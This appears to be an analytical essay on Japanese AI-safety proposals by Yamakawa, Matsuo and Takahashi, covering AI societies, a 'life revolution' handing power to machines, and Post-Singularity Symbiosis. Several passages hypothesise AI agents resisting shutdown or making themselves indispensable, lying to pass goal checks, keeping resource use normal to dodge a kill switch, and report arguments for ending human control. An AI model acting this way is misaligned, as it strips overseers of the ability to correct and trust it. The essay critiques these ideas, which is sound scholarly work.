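The singleton and multipolar outcomes and the term "decisive strategic advantage" come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. For the ecosystem outcome, Takahashi cites a 2017 work by Yamakawa, who developed the idea of a society of cooperating AIs. The only Yamakawa paper in the English translation's reference list is from 2019, so it can't have been a source for the 2018 original. The idea was in the original, though, since the 2018 conference programme lists "AI ecosystem" among Takahashi's keywords. The upper-bound outcome groups several sceptical arguments and has no single source.

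The analysis of the six constraints is Takahashi's own, but it draws on established results in physics and computer science, most of them from outside Japan. He used these results to turn Bostrom's question about strategy into one about energy, time and distance.

In a part of the argument that doesn't depend on physics, Takahashi expects autonomous agents to seek computing power, sensors and machinery that improve their predictions. This is a form of instrumental convergence, although he doesn't cite Omohundro. He suggests that whether a singleton or a multipolar world emerges may depend on designers' ability to limit that tendency, which is a problem for alignment research. In June 2024 Takahashi included the paper among ALIGN's projects.

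## Handing the keeping of peace to machines

Takahashi asked whether one machine could come to dominate the others. Yamakawa worried more about a world in which no one dominates but many people and machines could each destroy everyone. Between 2015 and 2024, he proposed giving machines a growing role in preventing this.

### Bombs in a small room

Yamakawa explained the danger to the Future of Life Institute in 2017 by comparing two places. If everyone stands in a large field with a bamboo spear, people may kill one another but are very unlikely to die out. If everyone holds a bomb in a very small room, any one of them can kill all the others. Technology strengthens the weapons and shrinks the room, removing the distance that used to be people's best protection. Ten people in a room could watch and trust one another, but he thought nobody could imagine trusting ten billion.

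Defences improve too, but usually in response to new weapons. He therefore expected periods when there would be no reliable way to stop someone from destroying humanity.

The illustrative half-life of 69 years, for ten million actors, corresponds to a risk of about 1 per cent a year and holds only if the number of actors stays the same. If the number doubled every ten years, humanity would have an even chance of surviving for about 25 years.

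The calculation also assumes that the actors decide independently. A war would break this assumption by making many of them more dangerous at once. Ten million copies of one AI program would also break it if they always acted alike, because they would count as a single actor. The risk would then depend on whether that one program was safe.

The same formula also supports keeping the most dangerous technology away from most people. With ten thousand actors instead of ten million, and the same illustrative chance of each one acting, the half-life would be about 69,000 years. This is too hopeful, since governments and armies may be more likely to act than the average person. But it shows how much Yamakawa's argument depends on the assumption that dangerous technology will spread whatever people do. Yamakawa and Matsuo later wrote that there was "no turning back" from this spread, but they did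 not examine controls on access.

### The ecosystem of shared intelligent agents

In July 2015 Yamakawa imagined a partnership between augmented human beings and various public AIs, an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents" (EcSIA). Supervised by a superintelligence, the ecosystem would balance everyone's happiness against the survival of humankind. People would still control its basic directions and would have to make sure that everyone got a proper share of the wealth.

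He didn't explain how people could steer something too complex for them to understand. It is possible in principle, since a central bank can influence an economy without following every purchase, but the bank can also measure prices and reverse a bad decision. People in EcSIA would need measurements that the AIs couldn't manipulate, and AIs that accepted correction.

Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that mixing humans and AIs would also make society more diverse. Nobody knows in advance which ways of living will survive rapid change, so a diverse society is more likely to include one that does. He admitted that this involves a significant sacrifice, because some of the choices will turn out badly.

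Diversity protects well against a disaster that kills only some kinds of people or machines, but it does little against an actor who can kill all of them. New kinds of powerful agent would increase the number of such actors, so the ecosystem needed some way to stop its members from fighting.

### Agents on an empty planet

Yamakawa took up that problem in 2019, in *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*, an article reprinted in the collection *Artificial Superintelligence*. He proposed a society of AI agents that would observe what people value, provide benefits, settle conflicts, and persuade and educate individuals and groups. It could keep the peace among humans under three conditions:

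1. The AI system runs continuously and stays stable.
2. It has a way of intervening that keeps the peace on the basis of common values.
3. People throughout the world can agree on at least a minimum of common values.

He suggested the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as possible common values but examined only the first condition. The article therefore covers whether the peacekeepers would fight among themselves, but not how they would stop people from fighting or whether people would accept it.

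Yamakawa used a thought experiment to keep human history and personal loyalties out of the argument. In it, people send a group of agents to an unknown planet with orders to make it habitable. The agents can manufacture more agents. They have to spread out and act on their own, because each must respond quickly to its surroundings and the planet may destroy some of them. They all have the same goal, and Yamakawa assumes that they never lie to or betray one another.

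Even these agents can come into conflict. Each one divides the common goal into smaller goals that suit its body, job and location, and these become fixed as what Yamakawa calls local values. For example, an agent that melts ice for water might flood another agent's power station, although both want to make the planet habitable.

The agents also can't be sure of one another's goals. Messages arrive late or not at all, and agents with different designs may understand the same goal differently. Comparing every agent's goals with every other's takes a great deal of computing, since a thousand agents make about 500,000 pairs and a million make about 500 billion. Agents can more easily predict others like themselves, so they form groups of similar members that compete with other groups for resources.

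Yamakawa proposes a distributed goal management system, which the agents run themselves with no central ruler. If two agents clash, a third decides how much each one's goal contributes to the common goal, and both must obey its decision. If an agent's goals no longer fit the common goal and it can't correct them, another agent calculates new ones for it. In an emergency, the agents can suspend an action or temporarily shut down one of them. The system succeeds if every agent can believe that all the others intend "socially acceptable goals", because then none has to prepare for an attack.

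The system relies heavily on the assumption that agents act in good faith. An agent that lied about its goals could pass the checks, and the agent that judges a dispute has its own local values. Yamakawa considered the system feasible but acknowledged that many technical problems remained.

He also thought it could start as a conventional AI system with human operators, but the operators could then skew its judgements in their own favour. Voting wouldn't solve the problem inside the AI society, since a program could copy itself until it had a majority.

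### The life revolution

In the 2019 article, the machines still worked for humanity, but by 2023 Yamakawa and Matsuo wanted them to take over. The two called this the "life revolution", in which humans give up their position as "technological ruler", the life form with the most influence over others through technology. Their reasons were that humans will not remain the most intelligent beings on Earth, and that all existing life reproduces in a way that leads to war.

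They set out the argument in a thinking process development diagram, a tool from Japanese research on accidents and failures. The analyst writes the main problem on the left and divides it into smaller problems until each is concrete enough to solve. The solutions then combine, level by level, into an answer to the main problem on the right. Yamakawa and Matsuo have 17 problems, each with a matching solution. The main one is how to escape mutual destruction by whoever rules technology, and the whole diagram depends on seven concrete problems in the middle:

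| Problem for life on Earth | Solution for digital life |
|---|---|
| New bodies and brains come only from self-replication | Factories can build any design |
| Evolution tests designs only in living organisms, so offspring stay close to their parents | Simulation can explore very different designs |
| Only members of the same species share design data | The whole society shares it |
| Unreliable communication creates suspicion | Digital communication is more reliable |
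| Brains have limited computing power | Computers are faster and have more capacity |
| Death is permanent, so intelligent individuals cling to life | Agents can sleep and restart |
| Life stores genetic information only by copying whole organisms | Digital storage is cheap |

The diagram clearly shows what the conclusion depends on. But it only matches old problems with solutions and has no place for new problems the solutions might cause.

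### From reproduction to war

Yamakawa and Matsuo's argument that biological life leads to war has five steps:

1. Organisms produce offspring much like themselves, and their numbers grow exponentially while resources last.
2. Each organism adapts to its own surroundings and pursues its own survival, because it lacks the computing power to work out what would be best for life as a whole.
3. Resources run short, and greedy groups overwhelm thrifty ones. Restraint therefore can't become the majority's habit.
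4. Animals and people prefer others who resemble them. Poor communication makes them suspicious of everyone else, so competition turns into conflict between groups.
5. Technology gives the groups weapons that can destroy the whole living world.

In a loosely connected world, the first four steps did little harm to life as a whole, because local wars didn't spread. The danger comes from adding the fifth step to the other four.

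The third step is plausible for bacteria in a dish and less so for people. Birth rates have fallen in many rich countries, including Japan, so people don't simply multiply until they run out of food. Yamakawa and Matsuo mention in a footnote that some species have fewer offspring and invest more in each when space is short, but they don't apply this to humans.

Governments also fight over territory, security and status when their populations are stable or shrinking. This supports the claim that human conflict will be hard to end, but weakens the claim that exponential reproduction is the main cause of that conflict. If war has other causes, a society could stop reproducing exponentially and still have wars.

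### From agents on demand to peace

In the digital society, agents would come into existence when there was work for them. The society could design each agent for its task, so the agent wouldn't need to resemble its maker and would have no species to defend. Each agent would communicate reliably with agents of other designs and have enough computing power to fit its goals to the common goal through the management system from the 2019 article. When an agent finished its work, it could sleep, and the society could keep it as data.

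Most agents would be dormant at any one time. Only three groups would stay active: those that manage the common goal, maintain and restart the stored agents, or develop science and technology. The society would therefore use only the resources it needed, which Yamakawa and Matsuo call "knowing contentment", a phrase with a long history in Chinese and Japanese thought.

None of this could happen soon, since digital systems can't survive without human help. Yamakawa and Matsuo note that a machine that could fully reproduce itself would need its own chip factory, so such a life form might be as big as a factory and perhaps easier to build in space. They think humanity's main remaining task is to teach a society of digital systems to support itself.

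### The withdrawn manuscript and its successor

Yamakawa and Matsuo wrote the life revolution paper for a journal and released it as a preprint, but it did not appear in the journal. In a background note to the follow-up paper, *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, Yamakawa (2024) explains only that the original submission was withdrawn "after careful consideration", not whether reviewers objected or the two men changed their minds.

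He submitted the new paper, without Matsuo as co-author, to a conference on robot ethics in August 2024. He kept the diagram and most of the argument about war and peace, but left out the sections on how humans would give up power. He also added a forecast that superintelligence would arrive within ten years and self-sustaining digital life forms several decades to a few hundred years later.

Yamakawa says he reworked the paper to emphasize how the findings contribute to human survival. He now concludes that a digital society can become "a stable foundation for sustaining human society". This doesn't follow from the diagram, whose last box describes only a digital society that sustains itself. A stable society of machines could support people, ignore them or get rid of them. Its stability alone wouldn't make support more likely; the machines would also need to have human survival as a goal.

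### Why digital agents might still compete

Both papers argue from instrumental convergence that humans can't count on controlling advanced AI. Yamakawa expects even a machine given a friendly goal by people to become more concerned with its own survival over time. But the agents in a digital society also receive their common goal from outside, so he has to explain why it wouldn't wear away as a friendly goal would.

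Part of his explanation is that survival is already close to the common goal, so the tendency helps to maintain it. This works for the society as a whole, but each agent could still put its own survival ahead of everyone else's.

The other part is sleep. An agent that can restart has less reason to fear being switched off than an animal has to fear death. But an agent that wants to finish a task still loses something if nobody wakes it. Yamakawa's 2019 article lists the dangers: somebody might destroy or alter the stored program, or the equipment needed to run it might no longer exist. The society would also have no reason to wake an agent it didn't need. An agent that understood this would try to stay awake or make itself indispensable.

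Copying is a bigger problem, because software can copy itself much faster than any animal can reproduce. Suppose one agent in a million ignored the rules and doubled its numbers every day. If the others didn't multiply or stop it, its copies would outnumber them in 20 days. The society could prevent this by controlling the computers that agents need to run, but then peace would depend on policing as well as on the nature of digital life. In the 2024 paper, Yamakawa himself warns that digital life forms multiplying exponentially could fight over resources and devastate the world.

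Better communication doesn't remove suspicion either, because a reliable channel can also carry lies. Unlike people, digital agents could let others inspect their programs and memory, but this would help only if the inspectors could work out a complex learning system's goals from the data. More computing power would make inspection easier but could also make the agents harder to understand.

A commenter on the online forum version of Yamakawa's 2024 paper raised a related danger. Harsh economic competition between digital beings might lead them to sacrifice their own values for efficiency, or their values might drift away from human ones. This is the same process by which greedy groups overwhelm thrifty ones in the argument about biological life. Yamakawa and Matsuo compare the history of human society with the design of a digital one. People have also designed institutions to keep the peace,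 and in 2019 Yamakawa acknowledged that the United Nations and international law had had some effect but hadn't ended war.

### Who chooses the common goal?

The diagram of the goal management system shows every agent with the same "common goal A". In 2019, A came from values that all of humanity could accept. The Sustainable Development Goals are a reasonable place to look for these values because governments agreed on them, but they include both economic growth and action on climate change. An AI settling a dispute between the two would have to trade one off against the other, and people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

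In 2023 Yamakawa and Matsuo replaced human values with the "survival of information", a goal they thought all life already shared. They meant that useful information should last and remain in use. They argued first that life needs information to keep its structure in a universe that tends towards disorder. Second, nearly any intelligent being has reason to preserve itself, so life may have evolved towards this goal without anyone setting it. Third, they saw no other promising candidate.

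The first two arguments describe what living things tend to do, so they can't establish what anyone ought to aim for. They also make preserving information a means to some other end. The third is weak because life may have no universal goal. Yamakawa and Matsuo admit the question is not easy.

Even if everyone accepted the goal, it wouldn't prevent disputes. Two groups of agents could agree that information should survive and still fight over which information to keep when storage ran short. Somebody would still have to rank the candidates, which might include human culture, whale songs and the agents' own memories.

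In another 2024 article, written in Japanese, Yamakawa describes "mutual alignment", in which humans and superintelligence both help set values and adjust to each other while respecting each other's sovereignty and dignity. He argues that people should recognize superintelligence as having rights, and that an AGI modelled on the human brain could act as a bridge because it would think like a person at nearly the speed of a superintelligence. People would have a say in principle, but the superintelligence would be much stronger, so it would need some reason to keep listening to them.

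### Would the survival of intelligence be enough?

By 2017, Yamakawa had already moved away from putting humans first. He told the Future of Life Institute, as "a very personal view", that surviving intelligence was worth preserving for the future universe. He said that if humanity's purpose were to spread intelligence through space, many kinds of being could carry it, including AIs, genetically modified people, and bacteria or viruses that became intelligent species. He suggested storing genetic information in something like a water bear, a tiny animal that can hibernate in extreme conditions, and sending it to other planets. He thought this would greatly reduce existential risk.

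It would do so mostly by changing what counts as a loss. The possibility that bacteria may one day build a civilization elsewhere does not reduce the risk for someone who wants people to survive. Yamakawa recognized this and said that his idea literally meant "abandoning humanity", although he hoped that humanity would continue in another form.

The life revolution reaches a similar end by a gentler route. Yamakawa and Matsuo took three stages from the scenarios of Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. At first, humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and digital life forms live together under property rights. Later, the machines protect people but hide their power so well that many doubt they exist. In the last stage, the machines inherit the world as humanity's descendants. In a survey by the institute, this last scenario came fifth. People preferred a different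 future, in which nobody has an incentive to build superintelligence, but Yamakawa and Matsuo thought that was unrealistic while companies were racing to develop AI.

Their safeguard for humanity is agents they call "digital sapiences", which would inherit human culture and patterns from human bodies, brains and genes. Some might be uploads of particular people. They would think as fast as the other machines and speak for humans who couldn't keep up. But they would last only as long as they were useful to the digital society. If these representatives stopped being useful, people would lose them when people needed them most.

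Yamakawa and Matsuo acknowledge that they don't know how to make the digital society self-sustaining or whether digital sapiences would be ready in time, and that they have only one rough path to a stable outcome. They also admit that they can't remove people's discomfort with the last stage, when the only traces of humanity would be human-like patterns in machines. If those patterns don't count as people, the last stage would itself be an existential catastrophe.

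They defend the revolution as the next best option if humans would otherwise ruin themselves through waste or war, or lose their dignity when machines push them aside. If people were certain to die out, leaving worthy successors would be better than leaving nothing. But people would have to hand over power before they knew whether they would die out. On the illustrative figures for the half-life, they have an even chance of surviving the next 69 years without handing over power. For people who care mainly about human survival, a handover would have to offer better odds than that, and neither paper estimates the odds after a handover.

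### Western precedents

The closest precedent Yamakawa cites is the "friendly supersingleton" of the American philosopher Émile Torres, who suggested that people might give power to a single, friendly global superintelligence, trading self-government for security. Yamakawa also took Torres's name for the danger posed by many actors, the "threat of universal unilateralism". In 2019 Yamakawa said his own proposal differed from Torres's because it spread the work among many agents and relied on technology he considered feasible, whereas Torres's relied on future technology.

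Having many agents would make the system harder to destroy, but it may make little difference to humans. If every agent follows one common goal and obeys the system's rulings, the society behaves in many ways like the single ruler Torres described. A mistake in the common goal would affect every agent.

The 2023 and 2024 papers also rely on other English-language work. The principle that intelligence will improve wherever it can comes from Steven J. Dick, a former chief historian of NASA. The idea that governments build up armies because they can't be sure of one another's intentions comes from offensive realism, a theory of international relations. Bostrom is a source for existential risk and instrumental convergence.

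Japanese engineers developed the diagram method and published it in a JSAI journal in 2002, and Yamakawa adapted the goal management system from existing work on planning by many agents. He differed most clearly from Torres in 2023, when he and Matsuo described humans giving up power mainly to protect life in general, rather than to protect themselves as in Torres's account. In 2024 Yamakawa made human survival central again, both in the paper on digital life forms and in his proposal for Post-Singularity Symbiosis.

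## Living with a superintelligence that cannot be controlled

In 2023 Yamakawa and Matsuo were prepared to let machines inherit the world. A year later Yamakawa proposed a research field, Post-Singularity Symbiosis (PSS), to study how people could survive alongside machines they couldn't control.

Yamakawa wasn't certain that control would fail. He acknowledged that superintelligence might take more than a century to perfect, or that people might decide to stop its development. In either case, nobody would need the field's results. He called PSS "humanity's last bastion of survival", something to prepare in case everything else failed.

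### The premise and the reasons for it

Yamakawa divides the premise that humans can't control superintelligence as they wish into three parts:

1. "Superintelligence arrival realism": a superintelligence beyond human control will very probably arrive, because the technology is becoming more feasible and halting its development is difficult.
2. "Superintelligence-centered long-termism": a superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve its own software and the hardware that runs it. He infers this from instrumental convergence.
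3. "Conditional preservation of human values": people accept the first two parts, and look for ways to adapt and survive while keeping as much of their current values as possible.

The third part is really an aim. The first part claims that nobody could control a superintelligence, but both reasons he gives there are about whether one will arrive. For the claim about control, he relies mostly on Bostrom's book.

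*Emergent Machine Ethics* (Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues, 2025) later gave fuller reasons. It argues that people who judge an AI's behaviour will fall behind once they can no longer understand it, that values developers fix in advance will go out of date as human values change, and that nobody can reliably control what happens when many advanced agents interact.

The point about human judges is the strongest, but it shows only that present methods won't be enough, not that no method could be, and researchers on scalable oversight are trying to solve this problem. The point about changing values counts against fixing them permanently, since people who still had control could update them. The point about many agents is harder to answer, because agents that behave well separately can do harm together, but a society of humans and AIs with nobody in charge would have the same problem.

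In *PSS 2025*, a call for papers for a workshop on PSS, Yamakawa (2024) also argued that the work becomes more crucial as humanity's chance of survival gets smaller. Raising that chance from 1 per cent to 10 per cent would increase it tenfold.

The tenfold figure makes the benefit look larger than it is, because a rise from 1 to 10 per cent is worth the same as a rise from 80 to 89 per cent. Suppose people have an even chance of keeping control and will certainly survive if they do. Raising their chance of surviving a loss of control from 1 to 10 per cent would raise their overall chance of survival from 50.5 to 55 per cent. Alignment and control researchers could achieve the same by reducing the chance of losing control from 50 to about 45.5 per cent. On these numbers, PSS is still worth some effort, particularly if few people are working on it, but not at the expense of much work on control.

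### What the field would study

Yamakawa defines PSS as an "interdisciplinary and preventive academic discipline" for a world in which a lasting superintelligence has the dominant influence. It has three research areas, whose themes he calls tentative.

Superintelligence Analysis is the study of the motives, decisions and behaviour of superintelligence. Researchers would simulate societies of many agents to see what values develop in them. They would also look for anything that could destabilise a society of superintelligences, such as a shortage of resources. Yamakawa suggests that superintelligence may be too risk-averse, because it would lack the human tendency to assume that things will stay normal. He also includes possible threats from extraterrestrial intelligence.

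Superintelligence Guidance is about influencing a superintelligence in ways that benefit humanity. Its themes include encouraging altruism, managing the period before a new superintelligence becomes stable, and using an AI modelled on the human brain as an interpreter between humans and the superintelligence.

The third area, Human Enhancement, covers education, a sense of purpose without work, new economic and political systems, decentralized societies and settlements in space. Despite its name, none of its themes is about changing human bodies or brains, such as through implants or genetic engineering. Yamakawa's abstract uses the term "human empowerment", which fits the themes better. He admits that moving into space may not help if a superintelligence wants to harm people.

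He also drafted ten principles for human survival. Four explicitly deal with life under the control of AI, including how people would redefine their dignity and rights and pass on their culture. Another is to build a decentralized society so that no single AI dominates. That would be good advice before a superintelligence takes over, but much harder to follow afterwards.

### How it relates to ordinary alignment work

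PSS is meant to include alignment and add to it. Yamakawa considers research on machine ethics and value alignment important but insufficient to control advanced AI fully. As earlier work in his first two areas, he cites a 2015 list of research priorities by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark and a 2015 book by Yampolskiy. Much of Superintelligence Guidance is therefore alignment research.

There is a difference in whose welfare counts. In the version for the Japanese AGI group, Yamakawa and colleagues want to improve the well-being of AI as well as humans. Okamoto, a co-author, commented on Yamakawa's English post that PSS approaches existential risk from a different perspective than conventional alignment, and that AI rights are an important part of symbiosis.

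*Emergent Machine Ethics* shows how close the practical work is. Its authors want AIs and humans to develop "co-creative ethics", norms that emerge as different intelligences deal with one another. To start the process, they would use established alignment methods:

- imitation learning, in which a system copies human behaviour
- inverse reinforcement learning, in which it works out from someone's behaviour what that person wants
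- an extension of Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles

Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues say they would use these methods to set the starting conditions, not to keep control permanently. They would explain the reasons for human values to the AI and let it become more independent over time. They also think a future superintelligence may judge humanity by how people treat today's AI.

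This year, a developer could do almost the same training whether the goal was control or symbiosis. The difference would appear when a system tried to change its initial values. A developer who wanted control would keep the power to correct the system, while one who wanted symbiosis would eventually let it decide and would have to trust that the starting conditions were good enough.

### Why would a superintelligence keep people alive?

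Yamakawa wants researchers to consider what humans are worth to a superintelligence and to estimate when it would no longer need them. In his writings and talks, he suggests several reasons it might keep humans.

One is information. He points out that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, first learned from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and became stronger. A superintelligence could also keep the records without keeping the people.

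In July 2025, somebody asked him what humans could offer AIs. According to the AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he answered that biological societies have built up robustness and redundancy over long periods and that AIs could learn from them. This is a better reason to preserve living societies, since nobody has written down everything that makes them robust. Still, an AI might learn as much from forests and insects, or from a small human population.

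Fear is another possible reason. In the Guidance area, Yamakawa suggests that people might develop a switch for a worldwide attack with electromagnetic pulses, which damage electronics, or pretend to have various kill switches. He warns that threats could destroy trust. A bluff described on a public forum is also unlikely to fool a superintelligence. His stated purpose is to make the superintelligence more robust against attacks, which would leave it with less to fear from people. Before then, a credible threat could give it a reason to disarm them first.

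The most durable reason for an uncontrollable superintelligence to treat people well would be that it cared about them for their own sake. *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism* (Yamakawa, 2024) considers a machine that values all sentient beings, whether or not they are useful to it. Such a machine would not abandon people when it stopped needing their work. But under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so Yamakawa acknowledges that intelligence alone may not make a superintelligence altruistic.

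His answer became the "benevolent convergence hypothesis", which suggests that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions (Yamakawa, 2025, *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*). By December 2025 he and his co-authors were careful to call such convergence a hope that people must work to realize. Even universal altruism might not favour humans as much as they would like, since a machine that cared equally about all sentient beings would probably object to how people treat farm animals.

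### How long would machines need human help?

The remaining reason is that computers need electricity, repairs and new chips, all of which people now provide. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) asks how long people will be needed for this.

He began by asking ChatGPT which technologies AI and robots would need to survive for a long time without human help. It produced ten categories. He then used further dialogue and his own knowledge to arrive at a list of 21 technologies in five groups: hardware, resources, sensing, learning and communication. They include technologies for repairing damage, finding materials, running chip factories and self-replication.

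He then asked language models to rate the difficulty of each technology on a scale from 1 to 5, in steps of 0.5. A rating of 1 meant that people could solve the problem within a few months to several years. A rating of 3 meant a few decades, and 5 meant that it might take more than a century. The models rated each technology for four situations, and he ran the exercise five times, once with ChatGPT 3.5, twice with ChatGPT 4 and twice with Google's Gemini. Four of the five runs gave broadly similar results:

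| Human help | Time to develop the technologies |
|---|---|
| People work beside the AI | Possibly several decades |
| People supply resources and operate equipment remotely | Just under a century for many technologies |
| None, on Earth | Several decades to more than a century, depending on the run |
| None, in space | More than a century |

The second Gemini run reversed the order, rating the technologies as easiest in space without people. Most of the ratings there were 2.5, which Yamakawa took to mean a few decades.

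He concluded that, with current technology, an AI would probably need more than 100 years to become fully independent of human support. But he also treated the odd result as a possible discovery. With Gemini's help, he argued that space might be easier because sunlight is plentiful, regulations would not apply, and failures would do little harm to people. A model can often generate plausible reasons for either answer, so this explanation is weak evidence that the reversed order was right.

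The best evidence that the ratings deserve little weight is that Yamakawa ran the same Gemini model twice in a similar way and got opposite answers. Agreement among the other four runs is also weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts, since three runs used OpenAI's models and all the models probably learned from much of the same text.

The list may make independence look harder than it is. Ethical ability was among the highest-rated technologies, and one item was the ability to act by the ethics of human society, which a machine that didn't care about people could survive without. In two of the runs, only self-replication and the ethical abilities would take AIs on Earth more than a century, so the estimate for a hostile or indifferent AI on Earth depends heavily on self-replication.

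The models' ratings may also be based on today's pace of research. Yamakawa notes that an AI could speed up research on learning software, because that research depends mainly on computers. Like Takahashi, he doesn't expect hardware to advance as quickly, which is a better reason than the ratings to expect some delay.

Yamakawa himself warned against putting too much trust in these predictions, but added that human forecasts can also lack clear logic and may be no more credible. That may be true, but it would only mean that both are unreliable. The study gives a useful list of what machines would need, and it is reasonable to think they would need people for a while, but the figure of a century has very little support.

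### Could people bargain with their labour?

Yamakawa thought humans could use their physical abilities to bargain with AI until it became independent. They would maintain the machines in exchange for knowledge that improved human lives. People could extend this period by delaying the technologies that AI needs.

This would work only if people acted together. A single government or company might accept an AI's offer of wealth or military power in return for building the robots and factories. Yamakawa also warned that an AI that wanted to survive might resist the delay, so people's attempt to stay useful could cause the conflict they were trying to avoid.

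If a superintelligence depended on human labor, it would have a reason to keep only the workers it needed. Running power stations and chip factories takes many people, but far fewer than eight billion. Yamakawa recognized that AI might treat humans as appendages and force them to work. People would also lose their leverage once machines could do the work, so they would have to use the time before then to secure something more lasting.

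In the life revolution, he had wanted people to give up this leverage by making machines self-sufficient. His 2024 study presents delaying AI's independence and promoting it as options, without choosing between them.

### From a workshop to a manifesto

PSS reached an international audience on 3 March 2025, at a workshop during the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference in Philadelphia. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference* (Alon, Annunziata and colleagues) includes an account by Ryota Takatsuki, one of the workshop's co-chairs. The organizers accepted 12 papers, eight of them for talks, on subjects such as consciousness, rights for AI and brain-machine interfaces. Taichiro Endo won the best paper prize for a proposal to support AI's growth through experience, much as one supports a child's development.

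Not all the speakers shared Yamakawa's approach. Yampolskiy argued that superintelligence can't be explained, predicted or controlled. Mark Miller, of the software company Agoric, recommended decentralized systems and a universal share of capital, since human skills would lose their economic value. Evan Miyazono, who runs Atlas Computing, thought that rule-based safety works better than value-based safety. He wanted to formalize safety specifications and automate the checking of AI systems, which would let humans keep a good deal of control.

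On 13 June 2025, at a technology trade show near Tokyo, Yamakawa launched *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025) under his own name. In its single sentence, signatories say they believe that humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is to let "diverse intelligences" live in symbiosis, flourish, protect each other's well-being and avert catastrophic risks. People could sign by name or anonymously.

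Nine people had signed by 10 June. Six were Japanese: Shunichi Amari, known for his mathematical work on neural networks; the AI researchers Hitoshi Matsubara and Tadahiro Taniguchi; the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi; a manga artist; and a science-fiction writer. The other three were Yampolskiy, Miller and Miyazono, the visiting keynote speakers from Philadelphia.

Almost anyone could agree with the sentence, including someone who wants strict control of AI. The accompanying announcement is more controversial. In it, Yamakawa calls for "equal coexistence with AI", which he presents as a response to a global trend towards controlling and suppressing advanced AI. He also proposes short-term efforts to suppress human conflicts that would harm frontier AIs. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signatory accepts the plan.

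### The dialogues

Support grew slowly. Yamakawa explains in *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* that he started a series of public discussions after hearing from people who hesitated to sign. There were four in 2025, on 15 July, 22 July, 22 August and 23 December.

At the first, speakers discussed why more people hadn't signed. They mentioned Western Christian ideas of humans as rulers of the world, instinctive fear of a superior being, and the position of employees at AI companies that officially describe AI as a tool. They also mentioned people who expect AI to overtake humans so quickly that one system dominates everyone. This last view is an argument against Yamakawa's plan, which needs a period in which AIs are advanced enough to cooperate with but not yet strong enough to ignore people. A very fast intelligence explosion might leave no such period.

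Matsubara, who has long worked on shogi programs, argued that people can live in symbiosis with AI even if it is only a tool. Programs now beat every professional, yet the top player, Sota Fujii, trains with them and has made shogi more popular than ever. According to the AI Alignment Network, Matsubara concluded that symbiosis has already begun, almost without people noticing.

The shogi example shows that people continue to value human skill after machines surpass it. It is less informative about superintelligence, because a shogi program has no plans outside the game and people, rather than the programs, chose to continue professional shogi.

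### An immune system and a treaty

Yamakawa's most concrete proposal is an "AI immune system", the theme of the second dialogue. This decentralized worldwide system would detect harmful AI activity, isolate it and quickly shut it down. It would be the first of six layers in a platform for developing AI and civilization together, part of a thousand-year plan.

The system is meant to stop what he calls an agent chain reaction, in which AI agents influence one another and cause an unintended cascade. Kazuya Saginawa, chief executive of the data-science company bitgrit, compared this to a pandemic. One agent could pass on false information, or a profitable but unethical practice, faster than people could respond.

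Saginawa's company uses human audits and digital certificates that let others check who made an AI and whether anyone has altered it. *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, from the AI Alignment Network, also describes a simpler defence from the discussion, which would shut down a system within ten seconds if it used an abnormal amount of computing resources. Both could be useful now. However, a certificate only proves where a program came from, and an unaltered program can still behave badly. A careful agent could also avoid being shut down by keeping its resource use normal.

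Saginawa asked how to decide what counts as deviant in a society with many beliefs. Yamakawa expected evidence to settle disputes about facts, but he thought disputes about values would need higher-level rules that let different values coexist. Somebody would still have to write those rules. The panel suggested that AIs might construct safety rules themselves, in which case people would have to trust the AIs' judgment of what counts as deviant.

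Hayashi proposed influencing the beliefs of groups of AIs that nobody could physically shut down, as campaigners influence voters. He called this "cognitive warfare against AI". He also recognized that language can implant false beliefs, so a superintelligence could presumably use the same method on people more skillfully.

The immune system provides some of the policing that Yamakawa's society of digital agents needed. It is also a form of control, because people would rely on some AIs to monitor and stop others, much as they do in scalable oversight. *Proposing Human Survival Strategy Based on the NAIA Vision* explicitly calls for moderate alignment, monitoring and control to prevent AI from betraying humanity. NAIA stands for Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement, Yamakawa's name for cooperation between humans and AIs.

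The proposed Mutual Benefit Treaty would be an international framework for joint defence, under which humans and AIs would together operate the immune system and the work on machine ethics worldwide. Decentralized groups of people whom the AIs trusted would help lead the transition from human government to joint government and finally to government by AI.

Treaties last when each side gains from them or fears the consequences of breaking them. From the first stage to the last, humans would have less to offer and less power to enforce a treaty, even as they needed one more. It is also unclear who could sign for the AIs, since today's developers can retrain or replace any system that agreed to the terms.

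### Could a fair ethics emerge without people enforcing it?

Yamakawa and his co-authors hope that machines will keep such promises because their ethics have become stable. They want to use an idea from game theory, the evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once most agents follow it, a few that behave differently can't do better and spread.

For example, suppose two agents that cooperate gain 3 each, while an agent that exploits a cooperator gains 5. If others catch the exploiter with probability d and fine it 4, its average gain is 5 − 4d. Cooperation is stable when 3 > 5 − 4d, that is, when others catch more than half of exploiters.

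The same example shows how humans could lose out. If people can't punish AIs and the AIs don't punish one another for exploiting people, d is zero and AIs gain by exploiting them. AIs could then have a stable and even admirable ethics among themselves that did not protect humans. *Emergent Machine Ethics* includes a system in which humans and AIs evaluate each other, but human evaluations would matter only if powerful AIs acted on them. The paper acknowledges that AIs might settle on an ethics without symbiosis, and that nobody knows whether genuine cooperation is possible across so large a difference in power. Its framework is still theoretical and has not been tested in large-scale experiments.

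### Does coexistence already require alignment?

The main objection comes from a reader who commented under *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* that people would have to solve alignment or control before they could coexist with a superintelligence as equals. Otherwise, the reader argued, the superintelligence could, and eventually would, do something catastrophic.

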